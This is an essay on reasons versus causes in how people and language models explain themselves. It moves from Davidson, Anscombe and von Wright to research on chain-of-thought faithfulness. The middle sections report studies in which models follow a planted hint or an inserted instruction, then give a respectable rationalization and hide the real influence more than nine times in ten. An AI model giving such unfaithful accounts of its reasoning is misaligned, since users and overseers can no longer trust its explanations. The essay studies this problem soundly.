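# Reasons and Causes in Judging How People and Language Models Explain Themselves

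## What a self-explanation claims

A self-explanation is an account that a person or a language model gives of why it acted or answered as it did. A language model is the program behind a chatbot, and it has learned from a large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Doctors explain their prescriptions, managers explain whom they hired, and people routinely ask chatbots for the reasons behind their answers. These explanations usually give a good reason for the act, but a good reason may have played no part in producing it. For example, a manager who rejected a candidate out of dislike may say, correctly, that the candidate lacked experience.

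Philosophers have argued about how reasons relate to causes since at least 1963, when Donald Davidson argued that the reason someone acts on is a cause of the action. In the 1970s, psychologists began testing whether people can say what influenced their choices. Researchers who study language models ask whether an explanation is "faithful" to the way the model reached its answer. All three groups need to know what a self-explanation claims before they can say whether it is true, and "the reason I did it" can mean more than one thing.

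### Three uses of "the reason"

A *justifying reason* is a consideration that really counts in favour of an act or answer, whether or not it motivated anyone. In *How many kinds of reasons?*, Alvarez (2009) gives the example of a job with poor promotion prospects. These count in favour of turning the job down, even for an applicant who never asked about them, though a high salary may count in favour of taking it.

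A *motivating reason* is the consideration in light of which the agent acted. In another of Alvarez's examples, Mike sells his car because he needs cash, and he saw that need as a reason to sell.

A *background cause* helps to explain why an agent acted, or why the agent took something as a reason, without being a consideration the agent acted on. Sandis (2015), in *Verbal Reports and 'Real' Reasons*, describes someone who gets hungry from the smell of a bakery, goes in and buys a loaf. The smell helps to explain the purchase, but he did not weigh it as a reason for buying bread. Moods, upbringing and an item's position on a shelf are often background causes too.

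Othello, a recurring example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, shows that the reasons that justify, motivate and explain an action can differ. He kills Desdemona because he falsely believes she has been unfaithful. Nothing justifies the killing. He was motivated by her supposed infidelity, which Alvarez would call only an apparent reason because it is not a fact. His jealousy also helps to explain the murder, but he did not treat being jealous as a reason to kill her.

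The labels mark different roles, and one fact can fill several of them. Alvarez points out that a drop in temperature is a reason for her to bring her tulips indoors, Mrs B's reason for bringing in hers, and the reason why Alvarez's own tulips, still outside, died. English does little to keep these roles separate. Sandis notes that "the reason for the cow's death was BSE" (mad cow disease) makes sense, while "the cow's reason for dying was BSE" does not. With people, both forms sound natural, so a listener can easily mistake a factor that explains what someone did for a consideration on which that person acted.

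### The referee and the professor

Suppose a referee for a scientific journal rejects a paper, citing a flaw in its statistics. The flaw is real and serious enough to justify rejection. But the author is a rival, and the referee decided to reject the paper when he saw the name. He then looked for a reason to give, and would have rejected the paper even if its statistics had been sound.

Suppose a user gives a language model a multiple-choice question and adds that a professor favours option B. The model answers B and gives a sound argument for B, but it would have answered B whatever the argument. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) describes similar tests, in which experimenters added to each question a remark that a Stanford professor thought a particular option was correct. They chose a professor because the user's own opinion swayed the models less.

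The referee's report and the model's argument are both *rationalizations*, justifications offered as explanations. Calling them that does not settle whether the stated reason was *operative*, meaning that it helped to produce the act, or *idle*, meaning that it did not. Either kind of reason may be sound or unsound, so there are four possibilities.

| | Operative reason | Idle reason |
|---|---|---|
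| **Sound reason** | The referee finds a real flaw and rejects the paper because of it. The model works out a valid argument for B and answers B because of it. | **The problem case.** The referee cites a real flaw, but the rivalry settled the matter. The model gives a valid argument for B, but the professor's opinion settled the matter. |
| **Unsound reason** | The referee misreads the statistics, thinks them flawed and rejects the paper for that. The model makes a slip in its argument and answers B because of the slip. | The referee cites a flaw that is not there, and the rivalry settled the matter. The model gives a bad argument for B, and the professor's opinion settled the matter. |

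An editor who knows statistics can find the right row by checking the paper. She can't find the column that way, because it depends on how the referee reached his verdict. If his reason is bad, she at least has cause to wonder what else led him to the verdict. A sound reason that played no part in the verdict is hard to detect, because it passes every check on its merits.

The reason the referee cites played no part in his decision, whether or not he is being honest. He may know that the rivalry decided it and hide this. Or he may believe that the statistics decided it, in which case he *confabulates*, meaning that he gives a sincere but ill-grounded account of his own conduct without knowing that it is ill-grounded.

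That the referee would have rejected the paper anyway is evidence that the flaw played no part in his decision, but it isn't proof, because people often act for several reasons at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy imagines someone who hoovers early in the morning both because there will be no time later and because the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour. Either reason might have been enough alone, and she may have acted on both. A referee could likewise reject a paper because of both the flaw and the rivalry, even if either would have been enough, though in the case described above the flaw contributed nothing. The encyclopedia also describes a government that taxes sugary drinks, which would reduce child obesity, because some of its members own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks. The reason for the tax is then "not, or not solely," the one that favours it,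 which leaves open that reducing obesity was also a reason.

A small change in the story moves it to another cell of the table. Suppose the rivalry makes the referee read more closely than he would a friend's paper. He goes through the statistics line by line, finds the flaw, gives it more weight than he otherwise might, and rejects the paper on that ground. If he had found nothing, he would have accepted it. Here the flaw is operative and the rivalry is a background cause. Sandis gives a similar example, Professor Moody, whose moods affect how he grades essays. The moods explain why he believes what he does about an essay, why he counts those beliefs as grounds for a grade, and how he weighs them. A reference to Julio Iglesias that strikes him as pedestrian one day might have struck him as imaginative on another. Sandis concludes that Moody deceives himself about how steady his standards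 are but still grades on the merits as he sees them.

The model's case has the same variant. The professor's remark may lead the model to construct an argument for B, and the answer may then depend on whether the argument works out. Statisticians call this *mediation*, meaning that an influence works through an intermediate step. Removing the professor's remark could change the answer in either version of the case, so that experiment alone cannot distinguish them. A further test is to remove or spoil the argument, which changes the answer only where the answer depended on the argument.

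### Text before the answer and text after it

Whether a model's written argument could have influenced its answer depends first on when the model wrote it. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It takes in all the text so far, computes the next token, adds it to the end and starts again. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compares this process to solving a problem on a whiteboard while losing one's memory every ten seconds. In each interval the solver can read the board and add a single word, and only what is on the board carries over to the next interval.

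The *chain of thought* is the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer, either because a user asks it to think step by step or because its developers trained it to do so. By the time the model computes the answer, this text is already on the board. The formula in *CRAFT* (2026), a paper on explainable control of radio networks, shows the dependence. With *x* for the question, *t* for the reasoning text and *y* for the answer, the probability of producing both texts is

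$$p(t, y \mid x) = p(t \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, t).$$

The reasoning *t* appears among the things on which the answer *y* depends, so it is in a position to be operative.

A model's written reasoning may have no effect on its answer. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) interrupted models at successive points in their reasoning and made them answer immediately. On about half of the multiple-choice questions, the answer never changed from the one the model gave with no reasoning. Even when reasoning text is useful, it doesn't have to be a full record of the work. Levy and colleagues illustrate this with the Catalan numbers, in which each term is computed from all the earlier ones. A program that writes down 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 and then 42 has used every earlier number on the list to reach 42, but the list does not state the rule it used.

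An explanation that a user requests afterwards stands in a different relation to the answer. In one of the procedures in *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026), the model first answers a question about an image, and only then does the experimenter ask it to explain that answer. If *e* is the explanation, the order becomes

$$p(y, e \mid x) = p(y \mid x)\; p(e \mid x, y),$$

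and *e* has no place in the term for *y*. The later text cannot have caused the answer. (A request for an explanation can affect the answer if it stands in the original question, because it is then part of *x*.)

An explanation written after the answer can still be true. The consideration it reports may have influenced the model before the model put it into words. If option C conflicts with a figure in the question, the conflict may have steered the model away from C, and the explanation may then mention it. Similarly, a referee normally writes the report after making up his mind, and nobody thinks the report untrue for that reason.

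Sarkar (2024) takes a harder line in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*. He argues that a model explaining an answer simply runs again and predicts more text, without looking back at the process behind the answer. If it has no access to information about that process, its explanation cannot reflect it. That condition is less certain than his title suggests. As Levy and colleagues describe the mechanism, a model rebuilds exactly the same internal states from the text at every step, so the states it computed from the question before answering are available again while it writes the explanation. Only experiments can show whether the explanation uses them. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), reading the explanations a model gave after answering helped other models predict what it would do in related cases, and for the best models the explanations corrected about a third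 of the wrong predictions. This does not show that the reported considerations produced the original answers, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the explanations have no connection to how the models decide.

A model can also arrive at a sensible explanation without this kind of access, by reading its own answer B and making a case for B, as any observer could. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore sets a stricter standard for introspection, requiring the internal state to influence the report directly rather than through text the model has already produced.

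A model's reasoning before an answer and its explanation afterwards can give different reasons. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, inserted sentences into models' reasoning that told them to leave an obvious item off a list, such as Einstein from a list of great scientists. The insertions reduced the share of lists containing the expected item by between 56 and 93 percentage points. When the inserted sentence gave an outrageous reason, such as hatred of humans, and the experimenters then asked about the omission, the models left out that reason more than nine times out of ten and gave a more respectable one.

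### Faithfulness and plausibility

Computer scientists have two terms for discussing explanations whose reasons are sound but played no part in producing the output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's *plausibility*, how convincing it seems to a human reader, from its *faithfulness*, how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. The distinction remains standard. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) use it in *From Plausible to Actionable* when they call models' self-explanations highly plausible but "questionably faithful".

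Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation of it. They think the worst outcome may be that the judge wrongly takes a convincing explanation to be the program's actual basis for the prediction. They conclude that faithfulness should be measured without human judgments of an explanation's quality. Such judgments measure plausibility, since anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg also reject measuring faithfulness by comparison with correct answers, because a faithful explanation of a wrong answer has to include the error behind it, as when the model that answers B because of a slip reports the slip as its reasoning.

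An explanation can help its users and still be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights the words a model supposedly relied on. It actually highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers that came with sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights wouldn't show which words mattered to the model.

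Plausibility is not quite the same as soundness, since people can find a bad argument convincing or reject a good one. An explanation can also cite a reason that helped produce the answer and still not be fully faithful, because it leaves out something else that helped as much. Partly for this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. Any explanation short enough to read will simplify the process it describes, so none would meet a strict standard. It is more useful to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given purpose, on a given kind of task or input.

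Whether the referee's explanation is adequate depends on what the editor wants to know. "The statistics" is a faithful answer if she wants to know on what ground he rejected the paper. But if she wants to know why he read it so much more harshly than other papers, that answer leaves out the main cause, the rivalry that led him to find the flaw.

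## Davidson's view that the reason acted on is a cause

A referee can know of a real flaw in a paper, and reject the paper, without rejecting it because of the flaw. Davidson argued that only causation could account for the difference between acting while having a reason and acting for that reason. He made the argument in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", a 1963 article that is the first essay in his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). Many of his contemporaries were convinced that reasons could not be causes. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, they held that even "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" did not explain the kneeling by giving its cause. Davidson did more than anyone to overturn that consensus.

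### From "and" to "because"

Davidson calls every explanation of an action by the agent's reasons a "rationalization", which is a wider use of the word than for a justification offered as an explanation. Such an explanation shows what the agent saw in the action. In one of his examples, a man saws a piano in half. The act makes sense once a neighbour learns that he wants to throw the piano out of the window and believes that sawing it in half will help. The want and the belief together form what Davidson calls a *primary reason*. His first condition, C1, tells us what a primary reason has to contain:

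> C1: A primary reason for an action, under a given description, consists of the agent's favourable attitude towards actions with some property and the agent's belief that this action, under that description, has that property.

Davidson calls the favourable attitude a "pro attitude". The term covers desires, moral principles, social conventions and passing whims. An agent can have a pro attitude towards an action without thinking it worth doing. Davidson remarks that a man might have a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint and yield to it without ever believing that it was a good idea.

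The words "under a given description" matter because one action can have many descriptions. In Davidson's example, he flips a switch, turns on the light and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler that he is at home. These are three descriptions of one action. His wish to turn on the light explains why he flips the switch, but it is not his reason for alerting the prowler.

C1 is easy to meet. The referee wants to keep unsound papers out of the journal and believes that rejecting this one will do so. He has this attitude and belief even if his rivalry with the author caused him to reject the paper. Meeting C1 therefore guarantees only that there was something to be said for the action from the agent's point of view, not that the agent acted for that reason.

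Davidson gives the example of a man who exercises, wants to lose weight, and thinks exercise would do it. All three things can be true of someone who exercises only because he likes the company at the gym. To say that the man exercised *because* he wanted to lose weight, Davidson thinks we must add a second condition, C2: "A primary reason for an action is its cause."

Davidson defends C2 by considering an account that does without it. A. I. Melden, one of the philosophers he was answering, had discussed a driver who raises his arm to signal a turn. Melden thought that the intention explains the movement by redescribing it as signalling, and that the road, the approaching turn and the rules make the redescription apt. Davidson agrees that explanations by reasons redescribe actions and fit them into a pattern. But suppose the driver knows he ought to signal and knows how, yet raises his arm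 at the right moment to wave to a friend. The setting is the same, and he had a reason to signal, but he did not raise his arm for that reason. Calling the movement "signalling" explains it only if he raised his arm because he meant to signal, and this "because" is what the account was supposed to explain.

### An argument that depends on its rivals

This argument does not prove that the missing link has to be causal. Davidson says that causation "alone promises to give an account" of the connection, "failing a satisfactory alternative". Kietzmann (2022) points out in *Anscombe's and von Wright's non-causalist response to Davidson's challenge* that this is an inference to the best explanation, and therefore a challenge. Anyone who denies that reasons are causes has to find another way to distinguish the reason someone acted on from the reasons they merely had. Elizabeth Anscombe and G. H.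 von Wright are among those whose work offers one.

Queloz (2018), in *Davidsonian Causalism and Wittgensteinian Anti-Causalism*, divides the challenge into two questions: how anybody can tell which reason a person acted on, and what makes it true that the person acted on that reason. C2 answers only the second. Hutto (1999), in *A cause for concern*, complains that calling reasons causes does not help explain how we determine the reasons for which we act. He is right, since accepting C2 does not help an editor tell what moved her referee. But the complaint does not refute C2 as an account of what she would need to find out.

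Davidson counts beliefs and desires as causes, even though they are states that can last for years before anyone acts on them, and the cause of an event is usually another event. He points out that people often name states as causes, as when they say a bridge collapsed because of a structural defect. There is normally also an event, such as the driver noticing his turn coming up, at which moment he signals. Kietzmann compares the desire to the solubility of a sugar cube. The cube dissolves because it is soluble and because someone drops it into coffee, and noticing the turn corresponds to dropping the cube.

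Many philosophers have since objected that a person's reasons are not states of mind. Alvarez (2013), in *Explaining Actions and Explaining Bodily Movements*, gives the example of watering her plants at dusk because water evaporates quickly in bright sunshine. Her reason is this fact about water, not her belief in it, although she could not have acted on the fact without being aware of it. She separates two claims that Davidson conflated: that explanations by reasons are causal explanations, and that the reason is itself a mental state that causes the action. Some philosophers accept the first and reject the second, and the distinction between operative and idle reasons requires only the first. If the referee's reason is the flaw, the flaw is operative only if his awareness of it helped cause the rejection.

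### Melden's objection

Melden argued that reasons could not be causes, in what became known as the *logical connection argument*. His book *Free Action* belonged to a series of short monographs that Davidson later called "small red books". *One Fell Swoop* (Sandis, 2015) describes most of the early ones as expressing suspicion of any philosophy that modelled the understanding of people on natural science.

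The argument starts from David Hume's principle that a cause and its effect must be distinct things. Cam (1978), in *The Logical Connection Argument*, observes that Melden and others took this to restrict how one may *describe* a cause and its effect. The impact of a stone and the breaking of a window are distinct in the required way, since each can be described without mentioning the other. A reason and an action do not seem to be, since one cannot say what the wish to turn on the light is without mentioning turning on the light. Melden concluded that the two are logically connected and so cannot be cause and effect.

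Davidson replies that causation holds between events, whereas logical connections hold between descriptions of them. Suppose that event A caused event B. We can then describe A as "the cause of B", which makes "the cause of B caused B" true by definition, but A still caused B. Many everyday descriptions also mention causes. Calling an injury a burn describes it by its cause, and nobody infers from this that heat did not cause the injury.

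The desire and the action are also less closely connected than they seem. "I wanted to turn on the light" does not entail "I turned on the light", because people often fail to do what they want. A desire also shows in feelings and in actions other than the one it explains, so it is more than a tendency to perform that action, and citing it adds information.

Davidson's position on this point has held up well. Kietzmann rejects C2 but accepts the reply to Melden. *The Logical Connection Argument* (1970), an article that shares its title with Cam's thesis, examines several versions of the argument and similarly concludes that none of them shows the causal theory to be inconsistent. It rejects the theory on the separate ground that intentions have to be understood by their goals. However, the reply to Melden shows only that reasons can be causes, so the whole positive case rests on the challenge.

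### The climber who lets go

Davidson did not think that C1 and C2 together were enough for acting on a reason. In "Freedom to Act" (1973), he imagines a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would do this. This want and belief unnerve him so much that his grip loosens, and the other man falls. The climber had a reason to let go, and it caused him to let go, but he did not do so intentionally or for that reason.

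Philosophers call this a *wayward causal chain*. Davidson discusses another example, which he credits to Daniel Bennett. A man shoots at his intended victim and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. Here the chain goes wrong outside the agent. David Armstrong proposed requiring the chain of events to match, at least roughly, the steps by which the agent reasoned that the action would work. The gunman's reasoning did not include a stampede, so the proposal excludes his case.

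This condition does not exclude the climber's case, because loosening his hold rids him of the weight, as he knew it would. The problem is inside him, in how his attitudes cause his hands to move. One might require that the want and the belief first cause a further want, to loosen his hold, which then causes the movement. Davidson answers that the same question then arises twice, about how the first want produced the second and how the second produced the movement. The reason has to cause the action "in the right way", and he despairs of spelling out what that way is.

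Queloz argues that this counts against the causal view, because Davidson's supporters cannot say which causal route is the right one without relying on the idea of acting for a reason, which is what they set out to explain. His objection weakens the inference to the best explanation by showing that the causal account is unfinished. But it doesn't justify dropping the causal condition, because the example of the man at the gym suggests that something like causation is necessary for acting for a reason, even though the climber example shows that it is not sufficient.

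The climber example also shows a limit of any test that checks only whether a stated reason had an effect. If the climber had not wanted to be rid of the weight, he would have kept his grip, so such a test would confirm "I let go because I wanted to be rid of him", which is false if it is meant to give the reason he acted on. Similarly, the flaw in the paper might infuriate the referee so much that he clicks "reject" when he meant to click "revise". If deleting a language model's written argument for B changes its answer, the text had an effect, but that effect might have come from the repeated letter B rather than from the argument's support for B. An experimenter could learn more by making the argument illogical while leaving every mention of B in place.

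Such a test can also err in the other direction. Davidson discusses a kind of case Harry Frankfurt made prominent, in which a man does something by choice and for his own reasons, but other forces would have made him do it if he had lacked those reasons. Davidson points out that without those reasons the man would not have done it intentionally. An experiment that records only the outcome will miss this difference.

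### Whether the content of a reason does any work

A further objection arose from Davidson's defence of C2 against H. L. A. Hart and A. M. Honoré, who had argued that reasons differ from ordinary causes because no laws connect them with actions. If a man hands over his wallet because someone threatened him, it does not follow that he would do so again in the same circumstances. Davidson replied that a causal claim implies that some law covers the two events, but not that the law uses the words of the claim. Suppose one newspaper reports a hurricane on page 5 and another reports the resulting catastrophe on page 13. The event reported on page 5 caused the event reported on page 13, but nobody would look for a law about events reported on those pages. Davidson suggested that the laws behind human action may be neurological, chemical or physical.

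He later developed this into a theory of mind called *anomalous monism*. The theory holds that every mental event that causes or is caused by a physical event is itself a physical event, and that strict laws apply to it only when it is described in physical terms, not in terms of beliefs and desires.

If laws connect the referee's belief with his verdict only under physical descriptions, then the belief seems to cause the verdict through its physical properties. Its *content*, the fact that it is about statistics, appears to make no difference. The view that mental properties have no effects of their own is called *epiphenomenalism*, and Hutto examines the charge that Davidson is committed to it.

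Davidson answers that causation is a relation between events that holds however they are described, so it makes no sense to ask under which description a belief caused an action. Hutto calls this the "extension reply". *Davidson's identity crisis* distinguishes a weak and a strong reading of the reply and presents a dilemma. The weak reading alone does not support Davidson's principle that a law covers every causal relation. Anything strong enough to support the principle would also justify the strong reading, which threatens the causal power, and even the reality, of the mental. In *A cause for concern*, Hutto concludes that philosophers should give up the causal view of reasons, though he also considers whether a different conception of causation would remove the difficulty.

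The objection bears directly on self-explanations. A referee who explains his verdict by saying "because the statistics were wrong" means that the verdict depended on what he believed, not just that a brain state that happened also to be a belief about statistics caused it.

Moya (1998), in *Reason and Causation in Davidson's Theory of Action Explanation*, traces both this problem and the climber case to Davidson's treatment of the fit between a reason and an action (C1) and the causal link between them (C2) as separate conditions. Davidson's account therefore doesn't require the causing to depend on the fit. Moya compares acting on a reason with drawing a conclusion. Someone who reasons well draws a conclusion because he sees that it follows from the premises, and someone who acts on a reason acts because he sees how the action fits what he wants and believes. On Moya's view, the climber's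 case goes wrong because seeing such a fit is not what made his hands open.

This better describes what C2 was meant to capture, but it does not finish the analysis. The climber might see that letting go fits what he wants, and that insight might be what unnerves him. Moya would say that letting go was still not a conclusion the climber drew, which is surely right, but the analysis then relies on "drawing a conclusion" to exclude such cases, as it relied before on "in the right way".

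Hutto's argument is a stronger objection to anomalous monism than to C2. Davidson's general theory of causation required physical laws behind every causal relation. A philosopher can give up that theory and still hold that the referee's belief about the statistics, with that content, helped to cause the rejection. Hutto would still object to some causalists, since he thinks that reducing the mental to the physical would lose what is special about explanations by reasons. The causal view also has to include content somehow, because a reason is operative only if the act depended on what the agent took to count in its favour.

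### Acting on one reason and not another

The philosopher George Botterill objects to an earlier step in the argument. Davidson's challenge is to explain how someone can have two reasons for an action and act on only one of them. Botterill doubts that there are such cases. People say things like "I did it because of this, not because of that", and they may be sincere, but they are reporting their conscious deliberation, which does not establish what moved them.

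His doubt rests on the idea that explanations by reasons are *contrastive*, meaning that they explain why someone did one thing rather than another. Suppose a woman takes a well-paid job near her parents. If we ask why she left her old job, which was also near her parents but paid less, the answer is the money. If we ask why she turned down an equally good salary abroad, the answer is her parents. Both answers are correct. Neither shows that the other reason had no influence, though a listener who heard only one answer could easily conclude that it had none.

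Botterill is right that "not because of that" is much harder to support than "because of this". The referee's case had to stipulate that the flaw contributed nothing. In a real journal office, nobody could tell this just from the referee's account or his memory of weighing the matter.

A person can still have a reason and not act on it, even when no reasons conflict. In "Freedom to Act", Davidson notes that a person may want something, believe that a certain action is the best way to get it, and fail to put the two together. A man who wants more exercise, and who knows that climbing stairs is exercise, may take the stairs only because the lift is full. If he never thought of exercise, we would hardly say that his wish for it moved him. Someone could insist that the wish influenced him without his noticing, but that would need evidence, and it would itself be a causal claim.

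### When a self-explanation is true

On the causal view, then, "I did it because of R" is true as a statement of the speaker's reason if it meets three conditions:

1. The speaker took R to count in favour of the action.
2. Taking it that way helped to cause the action.
3. It did so in the right way, through what the speaker saw in R and not by an accident such as the climber's loss of nerve.

Nobody has managed to state the third condition without using the idea of acting for a reason, so people have to judge it case by case. The conditions don't require R to be a good reason. A referee can explain himself truly by citing a flaw that he acted on but only thought he saw, and falsely by citing a real flaw that didn't influence him. The conditions also don't require R to be the only cause. "Only because of R" is a stronger claim, and it is the one that Botterill's doubt makes hard to establish.

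Davidson accepts that people usually know their own reasons without consulting any evidence, but he thinks they can be sincere and still wrong, especially when one of two motives is more flattering. His example is someone who is poisoning Charles, and who wants both to save him pain and to have him out of the way. If both motives moved the poisoner, the explanation "I want to save him pain" is true but incomplete. If only the wish to be rid of Charles did, that explanation is false, even if the poisoner believes it and Charles really is in pain.

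## Anscombe, von Wright and the view that reasons explain without being causes

Several philosophers have tried to meet Davidson's challenge without appealing to causes. On their versions of the *non-causal view*, something other than causation, such as the agent's own knowledge or purpose, makes a reason the one acted on. They still hold that an explanation can make an action look sensible and be false. Fritts writes in *Reasons Explanations (of Actions) as Structural Explanations* that explanations by reasons must be "truth-apt, not mere rationalizations". Non-causal philosophers disagree with Davidson, and with one another, about what would make such an explanation false.

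### A special sense of "Why?"

Anscombe, in *Intention* (1957), defines intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense in which a positive answer gives the person's reason for acting. O'Brien, in *Actions and questions*, calls this approach "strikingly social", because it begins with a question people ask each other rather than with mental states and their effects.

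Anscombe's question "Why?" asks for a person's reason for acting, but the same word can also ask for evidence or a cause. *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31* (Speaks 2004) gives an example of each. If I say that the cafeteria is serving french fries and you ask why, you want my evidence, and I may answer that the sign said so. If I say that the lights went out, you want a cause, such as a blown fuse. If I say that a man suddenly left a lecture, you want his reason, perhaps that he needed more coffee.

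A person asked why they are doing something can reject the question instead of answering it. Singh, in *Anscombe on Acting for Reasons*, imagines someone spraying a lawn with grass killer in the belief that it is weed killer. Asked "Why are you spraying grass killer on your lawn?", the gardener can only reply "This is grass killer?" The gardener sprayed the lawn intentionally, and can say why, but did not intentionally spray grass killer. The question also does not apply to involuntary movements, such as the jerk the body sometimes gives as a person falls asleep. But "for no particular reason" does answer it, just as "none" answers the question of how much money is in someone's pocket, so people can act intentionally without acting for a reason.

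Sometimes the answer to "Why?" names only a cause. A man who knocks a cup off a table may explain that he saw something and it made him jump. Anscombe calls what he saw a *mental cause*, meaning what someone would mention if asked what had produced an action, thought or feeling. The man knows this cause at once, without collecting evidence about himself, but he did not take it to count in favour of knocking over the cup. So immediate knowledge of something is not enough to make it a reason.

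Anscombe contrasts mental causes with motives, of which she distinguishes three kinds:

- A *backward-looking* motive, such as revenge or gratitude, concerns something that has already happened. The avenger thinks of a past event as a harm and of his own act as doing harm in return.
- A *motive-in-general*, such as friendship or love of truth, invites the listener to see the action in a certain light.
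- A *forward-looking* motive is a purpose that the action serves.

All three show why the action made sense to the person doing it. Anscombe summarises her discussion by writing that "a motive is not a cause at all". But she admits that the line between a reason and a mental cause is not always sharp, as in "I put it down because he told me to".

Browne (2018), in *Acting for a Reason*, illustrates this distinction with two cases. A walker sees a sign pointing left at a crossroads and turns left without thinking. A stranger who has never come across signposts sees only a plank with a tapered end, and something about it makes him decide to turn left. The sight of the sign prompted both of them to turn, but only the walker treated the sign as a reason.

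Browne argues that, contrary to what most readers think, Anscombe was not committed to denying that reasons are causes. Glock (2014), in *Reasons for Action*, finds some support for this in Anscombe's remark that intentional actions are not marked off "just by being subject to mental causality", which suggests that they are subject to it. Singh reads Anscombe as rejecting causes altogether, which is the more natural reading given Anscombe's later criticism of Davidson. Browne's contrast between the walker and the stranger holds on either reading, since even Davidson agrees that not every cause of an action is a reason for it.

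### Knowing what one is doing without looking

Anscombe still has to connect reasons with actions, and she does so through *practical knowledge*, which is what people know, without observing themselves, about what they are doing and why. In her main example, a man moves his arm up and down. By doing this he works a pump, by working the pump he refills the water supply of a house, and by refilling it he poisons the people inside. Each later description explains why he is moving his arm, and he knows this order without watching himself.

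Anscombe also holds that practical knowledge makes the action what it is. She borrows a phrase from Thomas Aquinas, who called such knowledge "the cause of what it understands". She means a *formal* cause, which gives a thing its structure, rather than an *efficient* cause, which produces it, as in Davidson's account. Singh compares this to the modern distinction between constituting something and causing it. If I wave to get your attention, my understanding that I am waving for that purpose is part of what I am doing, not a separate, earlier event that sets my arm moving.

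This knowledge is also unusual in that, when it does not match what the person does, the mistake can lie in the action. Anscombe imagines a man who goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. If the detective's list does not match the basket, the detective has recorded something wrongly, but if the shopper's list does not match, the shopper has bought the wrong thing. Anscombe says the same about someone who writes a word other than the one he thinks he is writing. As Kietzmann quotes her, the mistake is then "one of performance, not of judgment".

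This explains why people often respond to a mismatch by correcting what they are doing and not what they say about it. It doesn't make the original statement true. A shopper can have butter on his list and not buy any, and Anscombe asks how a director who cannot see a project can know what is being done if nobody carries out his orders. A referee who sincerely means to judge only the statistics, but lets the author's name decide, has arguably made a mistake in his refereeing. But an editor who asks why the paper failed still needs something more like the detective's list, which records what the shopper actually bought.

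Kietzmann answers Davidson's challenge by arguing that the reason someone acts on, unlike other reasons she has, figures in her practical knowledge. If Davidson's man at the gym understands what he is doing as spending time with friends, losing weight is not his reason. Kietzmann adds that the reason need not have come up in conscious deliberation, because people often act intentionally without deliberating. It is also not enough that the agent *could* have deliberated about the reason, since she could also have deliberated about reasons she did not act on.

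The answer handles the case of Davidson's climber well. His wish to be rid of the other man unnerves him and loosens his grip, but he doesn't understand himself as letting go in order to be rid of the man, so that was not his reason. Anscombe thought no causal link could settle whether an agent acted for the sake of an end, because we could still ask that question whatever link a causalist described. Singh notes, however, that the philosopher Sarah Paul has raised a parallel problem of "deviant formal causation" for non-causal views, so their advantage over causal views is open to dispute.

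### Ten carbon copies

Davidson objected that people can do something intentionally without knowing that they are doing it. In his example, he presses hard as he writes, intending to make ten legible carbon copies. He doesn't know whether the tenth copy is legible, but if it is, he is certainly making ten copies intentionally.

Kietzmann offers two replies. The first is that acting under this much uncertainty is unusual, and a theory of action should begin with typical cases. The second, from Michael Thompson, is that practical knowledge concerns an action in progress. "I am making ten copies" can be true of someone who has failed so far but can press harder or try again, just as "I am writing a book" can be true of someone having lunch. The example is then a problem only if the person making copies has a single attempt. Kietzmann does not think these replies settle the matter.

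Speaks discusses a more cautious repair by Kieran Setiya, who suggests that anyone who acts intentionally must be doing *something* that he believes he is doing. The copier meets this condition because he believes that he is pressing hard. The weaker principle is consistent with the example but can no longer pick out which actions are intentional. Davidson, who alerts a prowler without knowing it, also meets the condition because he believes that he is flipping a switch, but he does not alert the prowler intentionally.

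The carbon copier matters less for self-explanations than for the theory of action, because he knows why he is pressing so hard even if he may not know what he is achieving. Someone who knew what he was doing but was wrong about why would be a much more serious problem for self-explanations.

### Adrian's gift

Kietzmann describes such a person. Adrian gives money to his friend Betty, who is in financial trouble, and believes he is doing it to help her. In fact he wants to appear generous, to himself as much as to others, but he can't admit this. The reason in his practical "knowledge" is Betty's need, so on Anscombe's answer that is the reason he acted on, though most people would say it wasn't.

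Davidson can handle the case by supposing Adrian's mind is divided. Both sets of attitudes would make sense of the gift, but only the wish to look generous caused it.

Anscombe could insist that Adrian is right about his reason, and Singh thinks she has to, because on her view only the agent's own understanding of the action matters. A hidden wish to look generous could then be a mental cause of the gift but not Adrian's reason for it. Similarly, Anscombe denies that a person who does not know why he did something must have had a reason "if only he knew it", even if psychoanalysis later persuades him to accept one. Speaks, however, sees no way to defend her account of intentional action against the objection from self-deception.

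If a person's own understanding determined what his reason was, every sincere self-explanation would be true as a statement of the speaker's reason, which is hard to accept. The referee who believes that he rejected a paper for its statistics would be right about his reason, even if the author's name had settled the verdict before he read a page. Anscombe's defenders might reply that Adrian doesn't *know* that he is helping Betty for her sake, because it is false that he is, and nobody can know what is false. But then something besides his own understanding must make it false, and they would have to say what that is.

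### Fitting the reason to the rest of a life

In 1971 the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright accepted something like Anscombe's account. He wrote that his intention to ring a bell was the movement of his finger as he meant it, not a separate event behind the movement. He also argued that an intention and a suitable belief are logically connected to the action they explain. Kietzmann points out that this cannot meet Davidson's challenge to distinguish a reason the agent acted on from one he merely had, because the logical connection holds equally well for both. Von Wright later looked for the difference in the rest of the agent's conduct.

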